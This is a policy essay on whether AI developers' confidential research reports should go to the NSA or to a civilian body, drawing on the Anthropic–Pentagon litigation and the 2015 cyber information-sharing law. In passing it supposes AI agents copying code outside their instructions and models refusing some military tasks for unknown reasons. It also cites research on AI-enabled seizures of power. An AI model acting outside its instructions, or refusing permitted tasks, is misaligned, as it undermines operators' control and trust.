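It might be legal for the NSA to build a hacking model with a company's training method, which worries people who want reports to go elsewhere. They fear that sending reports to a security agency would militarise AI oversight, so that an office meant to watch for danger would end up serving military and intelligence work.

- The agency would feed reported findings into military or spying operations.
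- Its power as a customer would distort its judgement of the companies.
- It would prefer faster progress to caution.
- Rival states would take the arrangement for a military programme and speed up their own work.

An agency could be guilty of any one of these and innocent of the rest.

### Where the training method could go

Suppose the company sends part (c) of the sample report to the AI Security Center so that the NSA can check whether a foreign laboratory already has the method. The center works on defence, but the intercepted messages needed for the check are held by the signals intelligence staff, who break into foreign networks. Those staff would therefore have to learn the method before the NSA could check. The method could also easily reach Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, because the NSA's director has traditionally led both organizations.

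An engineer at the agency would notice that with this method, the scarce chips on classified networks could train three hacking models instead of one. Another engineer might look for weaknesses in the method that would help sabotage a foreign laboratory using it. A procurement officer might mention the idea to one of the company's competitors, since the Defense Department buys from several.

The company might have agreed to some of this secondary use if anybody had asked.

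There is no public case of an agency doing this with an AI company's confidential report. The nearest precedent concerns encryption. In 2006, NIST published a standard that included Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in it might be able to predict its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. If the NSA did plant it, the agency used its role as an adviser on defence to help its spies. The standard came from a civilian agency, so a civilian recipient gives little protection if it relies on the NSA for advice.

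### Deciding whether to disclose a flaw

The government handles one conflict of this kind through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials decide whether to tell a software maker about an unknown flaw or keep it secret to use for spying and hacking. Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. In *After the Flood* (2026), an article written with Jason Healey, he says some of the pressure to disclose came from inside the NSA, whose own hackers thought certain flaws too dangerous to keep.

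The White House published the rules in November 2017.

1. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five more to declare an interest and to accept or dispute the first agency's recommendation.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Ten departments and agencies have seats, including Commerce, Treasury, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA.
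4. If the board votes to disclose, the government should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. If it votes to keep the flaw, it looks at the decision again every year.

Board members consider how many people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. The rules favor disclosure. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had kept secret in earlier years. It doesn't publish how many it still keeps secret. Under the rules, a nondisclosure agreement with a company or a foreign partner can restrict what the board discloses. A president can change the whole process without Congress.

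Most of what a company would put in an internal AI research report falls outside the process or at its edge.

| Finding | Does the process cover it? | Possible secondary use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw that the model found in another company's software | Probably, if the maker doesn't know | Breaking into foreign networks |
| A weakness in an encryption algorithm | Unclear, since an algorithm may have no maker to warn | Reading intercepted messages |
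| A trick that gets past an AI model's safeguards | Unclear, since the rules exclude misuse of a product's features | Misusing models that foreign governments rely on |
| The training method in part (c) | No, since it isn't a flaw | Training the agency's own models |

No public process covers the training method. The existing process decides whether to disclose, but neither the company nor the NSA wants to disclose the method. A board modeled on that process would instead have to decide whether the NSA may use the method. The existing process is worth copying in one respect, because it gives a vote to agencies with no hackers of their own.

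Even part (a) could help the NSA's own hackers. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how AI may speed up the discovery of security flaws. An agency that learned early which flaws a new model can find would know which of its own hacking tools were about to stop working, and might hurry to use them.

A similar problem arises when companies report flaws to get them fixed, because the flaws can also be used to break in until they are repaired. The Defense Department takes part in Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026 to collect flaws from government and industry and coordinate repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that officials had not specified which agency would run the clearinghouse from day to day or how they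 would protect the data.

### What the NSA does with Mythos

The NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on the first of them before giving it to anyone outside the company, and in April 2026 news organisations reported that the NSA had begun deploying it. Defense One, citing the New York Times, describes the use as experimental. NSA staff use Mythos to test the defences of US military networks, and are testing how well it finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

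It's less clear whether the agency has used Mythos in an attack. In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, makes the strongest claim. A Ukrainian summary, Сизов (2026), *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, says more cautiously that the engineers were helping with particular applications, and that it was unclear whether they or the model were taking part in hacking operations.

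The distinction between testing Mythos and using it may not matter much in practice. If the NSA tests Mythos by finding a vulnerability in a Russian network, it could then exploit that vulnerability, which is part of its job.

This is good evidence that the NSA will use a powerful model for offence if it can get one, but not evidence of secondary use. Anthropic supplied the model for the agency to use, and by January 2026 the company's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations. A company that sends in a research report hasn't given that permission.

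### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

The Defense Department buys AI from the companies whose reports it might receive. Its dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a supplier refuses its terms.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a person deciding. According to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the department did not then regard these limits as a security risk.

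In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

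Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

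Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

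The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei. The department's rules require a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. Two days after the memo, he emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here," referring to a new draft of the contract.

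Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. By then the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door. Undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's public criticism. Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of the company.

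On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In the one such case that Lin's ruling describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

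Katsas also cited a disagreement about Claude's use in an overseas military operation. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned that use in a conversation with a software vendor, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

| | California, August | Washington, September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
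| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the split. The 2018 Act covers anyone who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, and the Washington majority decided that manipulating didn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had deceptive and subversive acts in mind. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Henderson worried that a contractor could now become a security risk just by being willing to enforce its contract. CCIA, a trade association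 for technology companies, has an interest in that argument, but it follows fairly directly from the majority's reasoning. The two courts also gave contradictory accounts of why officials acted, which the difference in wording doesn't explain.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

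### A supplier's control as a security risk

The department has a reasonable concern that a supplier could alter or restrict AI it relies on. Katsas wrote that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company is free to criticise the government and refuse its business, but that commanders face uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. In June, Trump directed agencies to ensure that no outside entity can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that the military depends on (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*).

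Anthropic can't switch Claude off remotely, so the main worry is that the company might train the next version to refuse tasks the current one performs. Testers could easily miss a refusal that occurs only in rare situations, and government lawyers argued in July that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the department to inspect as it would inspect hardware.

But the department could keep the old version, test the new one for longer, or buy from another company. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made the last point at the appeals hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Sharon Swingle, for the government, replied that officials had needed to act quickly and saw a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Anthropic's term for its limits). This reply is weak, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department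 move to another supplier.

The claim about customers is therefore the best supported of the four. The department's own security agency had vetted Anthropic for a year and a half and cleared it. An official who was still trying to close a deal with the company then wrote the memo calling it a threat. Even if the appeals court is right about the law, a department that can confuse a contract dispute with a security assessment is a poor judge of the companies it buys from.

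A customer can also be too lenient with a company whose product it needs. The NSA obtained exceptions that let it use Mythos despite the dispute. An agency that depends on a company's best model has a reason not to press that company too hard about the missing training code in part (d).

### Whether companies would still report candidly

Anthropic's descriptions of its safety work helped the government in court. Katsas quoted the company's chief science officer on training Claude to follow "normative principles", and Amodei on giving it an "identity, character, values, and personality". Both quotations became part of the explanation of why Claude might not do what the department wanted.

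Suppose the company in the sample report adds a sentence to part (a) saying that its undisclosed model declined 3% of military planning tasks in tests, and that nobody knows why. A safety evaluator would want to read that sentence more than almost anything else in the report. But a careful company lawyer would delete it, because under the September ruling a procurement official could cite it as evidence of a supply-chain risk regardless of the company's motives.

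Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures could "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. The dispute has given companies more to lose by being transparent, and CNAS (2025) had already predicted that voluntary information-sharing would probably prove insufficient as that happened.

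Two facts weaken this argument. The department acted after a public quarrel and a refused contract, not after a confidential report, so a company that reports privately and accepts "all lawful uses" has much less to fear. Anthropic also briefed officials on Mythos while it was suing the Defense Department, but those officials were eager to use the model, and it's easier to be candid about a product's strengths than about its failures.

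A civilian recipient would be only partly insulated. Treasury, the health department and several offices of the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products within days of Trump's order. Commerce also imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models. CAISI's staff work for the same president as the military, but CAISI buys far less AI, so they have less reason to confuse a supplier's terms with a safety problem.

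### Speed and caution

Security officials want AI quickly, as Trump's June directive shows. Hegseth's January memo on AI strategy includes a section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, sees China as a threat "in every domain", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’: NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race*. Someone who thinks this way could see a 2.2-fold speed-up in part (b) as good news.

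Security agencies also have their own reasons to fear unreliable AI, since soldiers may die if a system misreads a target. The same June directive requires systems to be robust, steerable and controllable, and holds commanders accountable for them. In his memo, however unfair it was to Anthropic, Michael dwelt on hidden biases and how easily somebody could manipulate a model. Kosiba says people will always have to "double-, triple-check" the NSA's use of AI against the law.

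The NSA reportedly asked companies to pause their cryptography research, which shows that the agency will sometimes slow AI down, but it apparently did so to protect secrets from China. Security officials have shown that they care whether the AI they use works and whether rivals can steal it. They have shown less interest in the main question raised by part (b), which is whether a company is automating its research faster than it can supervise the results.

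Good intentions might not be enough, because information can intensify a race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses how much effort to put into safety. More effort slows the team down, but less makes a disaster more likely if that team wins. They found that the danger rises, on average, when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities.

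In a race between two teams, a team that knows it is nine months ahead can spend most of that time on safety and still win. If it learns that its lead is only one month, it has to cut nearly all of that work. In this model, the harm from discovering close races outweighs the benefit of discovering comfortable leads.

An NSA comparison of part (b) with a foreign programme would provide this kind of information. The model assumes that nobody can make the teams cooperate, but a government that learned of a large lead could require its companies to use some of it on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy lead gives a country time to make AI safe, and that the national security state should therefore take charge. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reasons for racing are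 also reasons not to race. For example, if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, its rival has a strong motive to attack before the leader finishes.

The central question in the dispute is whether officials would use up a lead or only try to extend it. The June directive calls for them to maintain "overmatch against every adversary", which suggests they would try to extend it. Civilian officials would feel the same pressure, since the Commerce Department exists partly to promote American industry, but they would not also be planning to use the resulting models in a war.

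### Concentration of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a different danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and those people can refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group with exclusive access to the best systems might not need them. A president would have an advantage over Congress, the courts and the public if the president's security agencies alone knew what the undisclosed models could do.

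The same paper warns about company executives, who already have exclusive access to undisclosed models. A report to the NSA ends the company's monopoly on the knowledge, so it can reduce the concentration of power as well as increase it. The effect depends on how many independent groups learn of the research. If only the NSA and the president's staff read the report, the company and the White House share a secret that either can use to put pressure on the other. If a congressional committee and a civilian agency also read it, using it that way becomes much harder.

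Anthropic's limit on surveillance concerns the same danger. The White House promises never to use AI for "unlawful surveillance" of Americans, which is reassuring only if the law forbids the surveillance people fear. Amodei objected that the law may not forbid it. The NSA's telephone records programme ran for years under a secret interpretation of the law, and a future programme like it could use AI to read what it collects.

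### How rival states might react

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how a state that arms only to protect itself can frighten its neighbours into arming too, because they can't be sure of its intentions. An American law that made the NSA the recipient of AI companies' research might look to Beijing like the start of a military project, even if Congress wanted only safety. China might respond by speeding up its own work or by attacking the American project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will sabotage a rival's project if they think the rival is close to AI dominance.

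Governments and their advisers tend to read each other this way. In July 2026, Xi Jinping gave a speech presenting China as the leader of a new global AI order. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the speech as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. Chinese analysts could be equally suspicious of an American reporting law.

However, they probably assume military involvement already. The Defense Department publicly announced its agreements with eight AI companies. When the Financial Times reported on the Anthropic engineers at the NSA, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti carried the story by the next morning (*СМИ*, 2026). If Chinese planners are already 95% sure (an invented figure) that the NSA sees American companies' best work, a law confirming this can't change their plans much. Sending the reports to CAISI wouldn't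 reassure them either if they expected CAISI to pass copies to the NSA.

The choice of recipient could matter more if the United States and China ever wanted to check each other's AI research under an agreement. In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons, and Iraq accused them of spying for the United States. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors long before that, so the spying doesn't fully explain why the inspections broke down, but it did make Iraq's accusation true. The UN replaced the inspection body that year, and inspectors didn't return to Iraq until late 2002. China would have a similar objection to American inspectors from the NSA or from an office known to share its files with the NSA.

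## Ways to divide receipt, analysis and use

A law could send reports to the NSA but bar most of the agency from seeing them, or send them to CAISI and let a few NSA analysts read selected pages. There are at least four ways to divide receipt, analysis and use.

1. A security agency receives everything and decides who else sees it.
2. A civilian body receives everything and passes selected material to the security agencies.
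3. Both receive the whole report at the same time.
4. The company splits the report, sending incidents to security agencies and research measures to a civilian body.

IFP's central hub is a version of the second, and the America First Policy Institute's monthly reports are a version of the third. Congress made a similar choice when it decided which agency should receive companies' data on cyberattacks, and the government has almost eleven years of experience with the result.

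### The fight over sending threat data to the NSA

In November 2011, two leaders of the House Intelligence Committee introduced the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA). It would have protected companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks with the government, including directly with the NSA. Supporters argued that the NSA knew the most about foreign hackers and needed to see attacks as they happened. Civil liberties groups feared that customers' private messages would reach a military spy agency along with the attack data.

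The House passed the bill in 2012 and a revised version in 2013. The White House threatened to veto both versions and wanted companies' information to enter the government through a civilian agency, the Department of Homeland Security. The Senate never voted on either. Snowden's leaks, which began two months after the second House vote, made it much harder to defend sending more of Americans' data directly to the NSA.

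In December 2015, Congress passed a compromise, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. (It has the same initials as CISA, the agency that now runs its main system, so "the 2015 Act" is clearer.)

### A civilian entrance with copies for everyone

The 2015 Act required the Homeland Security Department to build a system for receiving "cyber threat indicators", which are technical traces of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server. The official text, in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, allows the president to choose another department to run a second system, but not "the Department of Defense (including the National Security Agency)".

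This kept the NSA from running the intake system but not from getting the data. The system has to copy each indicator automatically to six departments, including Defense, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The heads of all the recipients must agree to any control that delays the copies, and the control must apply to every recipient equally, so Homeland Security can't hold back only the Defense Department's copy. Senator Wyden said the law was really a surveillance bill.

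Congress relied mainly on limits on use. Agencies may use the indicators only for listed purposes, including cybersecurity, responding to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes, such as espionage and trade secret theft. They can't use the indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, although the indicators may inform cybersecurity rules. They must also withhold them from freedom of information requesters, and a company that shares a trade secret keeps its legal protection for it.

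The Act encourages companies to report through Homeland Security, a civilian department, but doesn't require it. They can email the NSA instead, but the Act's protection from lawsuits generally covers electronic reports only if they go through Homeland Security. Under a later part of the text on GovInfo, agencies also can't use the Act to make a contract depend on whether a company shares its data.

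That later part may also contain a loophole. Under one clause, nothing in the law affects "authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities", but under another, agencies gain no new authority to use the data for purposes not on the list. A government lawyer could cite the first clause to justify using an indicator in ordinary spying, and a company's lawyer could cite the second to object. A law on AI research reports would need to settle whether such use is allowed, because a training method is far more useful to the NSA than a server address.

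The 2015 Act would cover only the technical traces in part (d) of the sample report. Daniel, the former cybersecurity coordinator, now leads an alliance of companies that share threat data. He says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to add terms for newer threats such as distillation attacks.

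### What auditors found

*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, reports that CISA's automated sharing system had 304 participants in 2020 and 105 in 2024. The system costs about $1 million a month to run.

The number of indicators fell from 9.9 million in 2021 to about 810,000 in 2022, after one federal agency stopped contributing. It passed ten million again in 2024 because one private security platform had joined and supplied more than 80% of the material. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, all private organisations. Those ten found the system useful, but participants who had given up on it were probably less likely to reply.

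Inspectors general from across the government reviewed the same two years, 2023 and 2024, in IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). They confirmed that the NSA was receiving indicators from the system. They judged the sharing timely and adequate overall, but their detailed findings were less favorable.

- **Delay.** The Treasury's security centre received some information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active. A firewall also blocked sensitive data after a system update, and Defense Department staff transferred indicators by hand from May 2023 to January 2024.
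- **Secrecy.** Treasury officials said that other agencies' threat information was typically classified, which made it much less useful, and that it often lost its context when somebody declassified it. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 after deciding that they cost more than their results justified.
- **Prosecutions.** The law required a count of the prosecutions that used shared information, but the Justice Department never kept one. Senior prosecutors generally couldn't recall any case in which they had used it as evidence.

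The inspectors found no known harm to anyone's privacy. That is mildly reassuring, but the finding relies largely on what the agencies' own officials told them, and officials might not notice or admit misuse.

Some of the system's problems wouldn't apply to reports on AI research. Five or six companies legally required to report wouldn't stop taking part as the volunteers did. But copying information quickly didn't ensure that the receiving agency could use it, and a quarterly report on AI research needs far more interpretation than a server address.

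### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 Act was due to expire after ten years. It lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again for a few days around the end of January 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). Trump signed a renewal on 3 February that covered the gap retroactively, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the deadline to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

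The Act is therefore in force in early December 2026, but it is close to expiring. In late November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave 11 December as the expiry date. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version wouldn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long renewal without new limits on government pressure over online speech.

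Daniel told Roll Call that existing members had kept sharing much as before, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. AI companies might react similarly if their legal protection could lapse in any budget dispute.

### How defence contractors report

Defence contractors already report cyber incidents to the military. A standard clause in Defense Department contracts requires a company to report any incident that affects protected defence information, or the systems that hold it, on a department website within 72 hours of discovering it. The company must also submit any malicious software it isolates and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case investigators want them.

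The reports go to the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, a forensic unit separate from the NSA. According to the Intelligence Community's Office of the Inspector General, the center uses what it learns to warn the department, other agencies and private companies. So a military body that is not a spy agency can receive companies' secrets.

Unlike the 2015 Act, the 72-hour clause is compulsory, applies only through a contract, and covers only systems connected with defence work. It therefore does not bind a developer that sells nothing to the military. It would cover the theft in part (d) only if the contractor's account had reached a system connected with defence work, and the servers where researchers train new models might not qualify.

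The third difference concerns use. The clause lets the department release a contractor's own information outside the department for "national security purposes", a much vaguer limit than the list in the 2015 Act. The contractor is also reporting its failures to its customer, and after Anthropic's dispute with the department, an AI company would have good reason to interpret "incident" narrowly.

### One report on four routes

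The timings in this example are invented. The company discovers the copying in part (d) on day 0. It has to send an alert by day 3 and the rest of the report on day 45. An agency takes ten days to pass material to another agency, which is quick compared with some of the delays at the Treasury. Suppose the company relies on the alert instead of phoning the FBI on day 0.

**If the NSA is the only recipient**, its analysts can search their records for the outside address on day 3 and look for the training method in intercepts on day 45. The FBI hears about the contractor on day 13. CAISI, the body best placed to check the 40% figure in part (b), sees that part only if somebody at the NSA sends it. The most likely failure is that nobody does, because an analyst looking for spies may see nothing urgent in part (b), and sharing the report takes extra work once the agency has added classified notes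 to it.

**If CAISI receives everything first**, it can start testing the model and questioning the company on day 45, but the FBI and the NSA start work on the theft ten days late. CAISI's staff also have to recognise what would interest a counterintelligence officer. They might forward the server address but leave out the project's code name, which an NSA analyst might need to understand an intercept.

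The inspectors general found that the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, generally shared threat indicators only when it had to. The finding concerns the department's network security staff rather than CAISI, but it suggests that a civilian recipient needs a legal duty to pass information on. The 2015 Act's solution is automatic copying, which works for server addresses because a computer can sort them. But if CAISI automatically forwarded whole reports, the NSA would become a second full recipient.

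**Sending the report to both agencies at once** means that neither can keep it from the other, and the company can't give them different accounts. Two teams might also reach different estimates of the speed-up, which would warn officials not to trust either too much. However, this creates a second full copy of part (c) and a second set of questions for the company. Each agency may also assume that the other has called the FBI, which could give the contractor weeks to wipe the evidence.

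**Splitting the report** gets part (d) to the FBI and the NSA on day 3 and parts (a) and (b) to CAISI on day 45. CAISI then sends the NSA the main figures for its comparison with foreign laboratories. Part (c) fits neither category because it is a research result that a foreign spy would want. The company could give a short description to a few named readers at the NSA and tell CAISI only that the method cuts computing needs to a third. If part (c) described a weakness in encryption instead, the NSA should get all of it.

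This arrangement tends to fail when an incident could fit either category, because the company chooses which one to report. If the company doesn't know whether a spy or one of its own AI agents copied the code, it can report the incident only as suspected espionage, and CAISI may never learn that the company's agents could be acting outside their instructions. A company embarrassed by its agents has a motive to do this. A law could prevent it by requiring companies to report any incident of unknown cause to both sides.

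| Part | NSA alone | CAISI first | Both at once | Split by content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Capability scores | NSA, day 45: compares with foreign models. CAISI, day 55, if the NSA shares them | CAISI, day 45: tests the model. NSA, day 55: foreign comparison | Both, day 45: separate tests and a foreign comparison | CAISI, day 45: tests the model. NSA, day 55: foreign comparison |
| (b) Automation and speed-up | NSA, day 45: estimates the American lead. CAISI, day 55, if the NSA shares it | CAISI, day 45: checks the company's figures. NSA, day 55: estimates the lead | Both, day 45: CAISI checks, NSA estimates the lead | CAISI, day 45: checks the figures. NSA, day 55: headline speed-up only |
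| (c) Training method | NSA, day 45: looks for it in intercepts | CAISI, day 45: interprets the speed-up. NSA, day 55: looks for it in intercepts, if CAISI sends it | Both, day 45: same uses, two full copies | A few NSA readers, day 45: look for it in intercepts. CAISI, day 45: learns only the size of the saving |
| (d) Suspected intrusion | NSA, day 3: searches its records. FBI, day 13: investigates | CAISI, day 3: asks whether an AI agent did it. FBI and NSA, day 13: investigate and search | CAISI and NSA, day 3: same uses. FBI, day 13, if either agency calls | FBI and NSA, day 3: investigate and search. CAISI, day 3, if the law covers unknown causes |

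The split's advantage over the other three is that no single agency holds the whole document. It looks fastest on part (d) only because it makes the FBI a recipient, and any of the other three could do the same. Dividing the document also makes connections between its parts harder to notice. If the theft happened days after the model's scores jumped, somebody would have to see both (a) and (d) to suspect that the thief knew about the jump.

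### Limits on what recipients may do

A **purpose limit** lists the permitted uses of a report and forbids the rest. For AI research, the list might include investigating theft, comparing American and foreign progress, and judging whether a model is dangerous, but not training the government's own models. Congress shouldn't copy the 2015 Act's near-total ban on regulatory use. That ban makes sense for a company that has suffered an attack, but officials may need to act on a report showing that the company itself is doing something dangerous.

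Since a company can rarely detect secondary use, enforcement would depend on people inside the government. An **access log**, which records who opened each part and why, works well for secret material because a cleared inspector can check it without publishing anything. But it can't show whether an engineer who opened part (c) later described it to a colleague.

For that reason, the number of readers matters more than the quality of the log. **Separating the readers from offensive units** is difficult when the signals intelligence staff hold the intercepts, but the NSA could reverse the search. Only a handful of readers would know the training method, and intercept analysts would send them any unfamiliar AI technique they found. This would miss messages that no analyst thought unusual, but it would keep the method away from the agency's hackers, and an inspector could check that none of the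 readers worked for them.

**A bar on using reports in procurement or retaliation** is easier to enforce, because a company knows when it has lost a contract and can sue. A judge can then demand the officials' memos, as happened in Anthropic's case. Proving that an official relied on the company's reports would still be hard. Congress could require officials to certify, before excluding a reporting company, that they hadn't used its reports. An inspector could compare the certificate with the access log.

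The best objection is that the military might unknowingly buy a model that refuses some military tasks, even though its maker had privately admitted this. The department could avoid this by asking about refusals during contract negotiations, when the company would know how officials meant to use the answer.

Hiding the company's name would help less. DHS OIG explains that under the 2015 Act's system, other agencies learn who sent an indicator only if the sender agrees. But there are so few leading AI developers that an expert could often guess from the figures which company wrote part (b). The traces in part (d) are easier to share anonymously, since a hostile server's address needn't identify the victim.

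**Audits** work under secrecy if the auditors have clearances and the agency keeps the right records. The 2015 Act requires inspectors general to publish an unclassified report every two years and allows a classified annex if necessary. The count of prosecutions is missing because the law required the figure but nobody had to record it. A reporting law should therefore require agencies to log each use when it happens.

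Inspectors general may also lack the expertise to judge a comparison of training methods. Liu suggests using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres have technical staff with security clearances and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, don't depend on AI developers for money. But the Defense Department funds several of them, so they would be better at finding the NSA's technical mistakes than at criticising how it uses the reports it receives.

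Outsiders can partly enforce a requirement for a **public summary**, because they can see when the summary is late or incomplete. To keep an agency from filling it with generalities, the law could require the agency to state how many reports it received, how many other offices saw them, how many warnings it sent back to companies and how long those warnings took. None of these figures would reveal a training method. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the figures were true, but an inspector general could check them against the log.

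**Declassification dates** are weaker. Congress could require the NSA to release its analyses of part (b) after two years instead of the usual ten, with an exception for intelligence sources. The public would know if the agency missed the date, but not whether it had good reason to black out passages. A cleared reviewer outside the NSA would have to judge that.

**Expiry** needs no inspector, because the reporting duty ends unless Congress renews it. Legislators have to review the arrangement, but one senator can also hold up renewal over another issue, as Paul has done. The limits on use shouldn't expire with the duty. According to IC OIG, the 2015 Act's terms still govern information that agencies received before the Act lapses. Without a similar rule, the NSA could wait for an AI reporting law to expire and then use the method in part (c) to train its own models.
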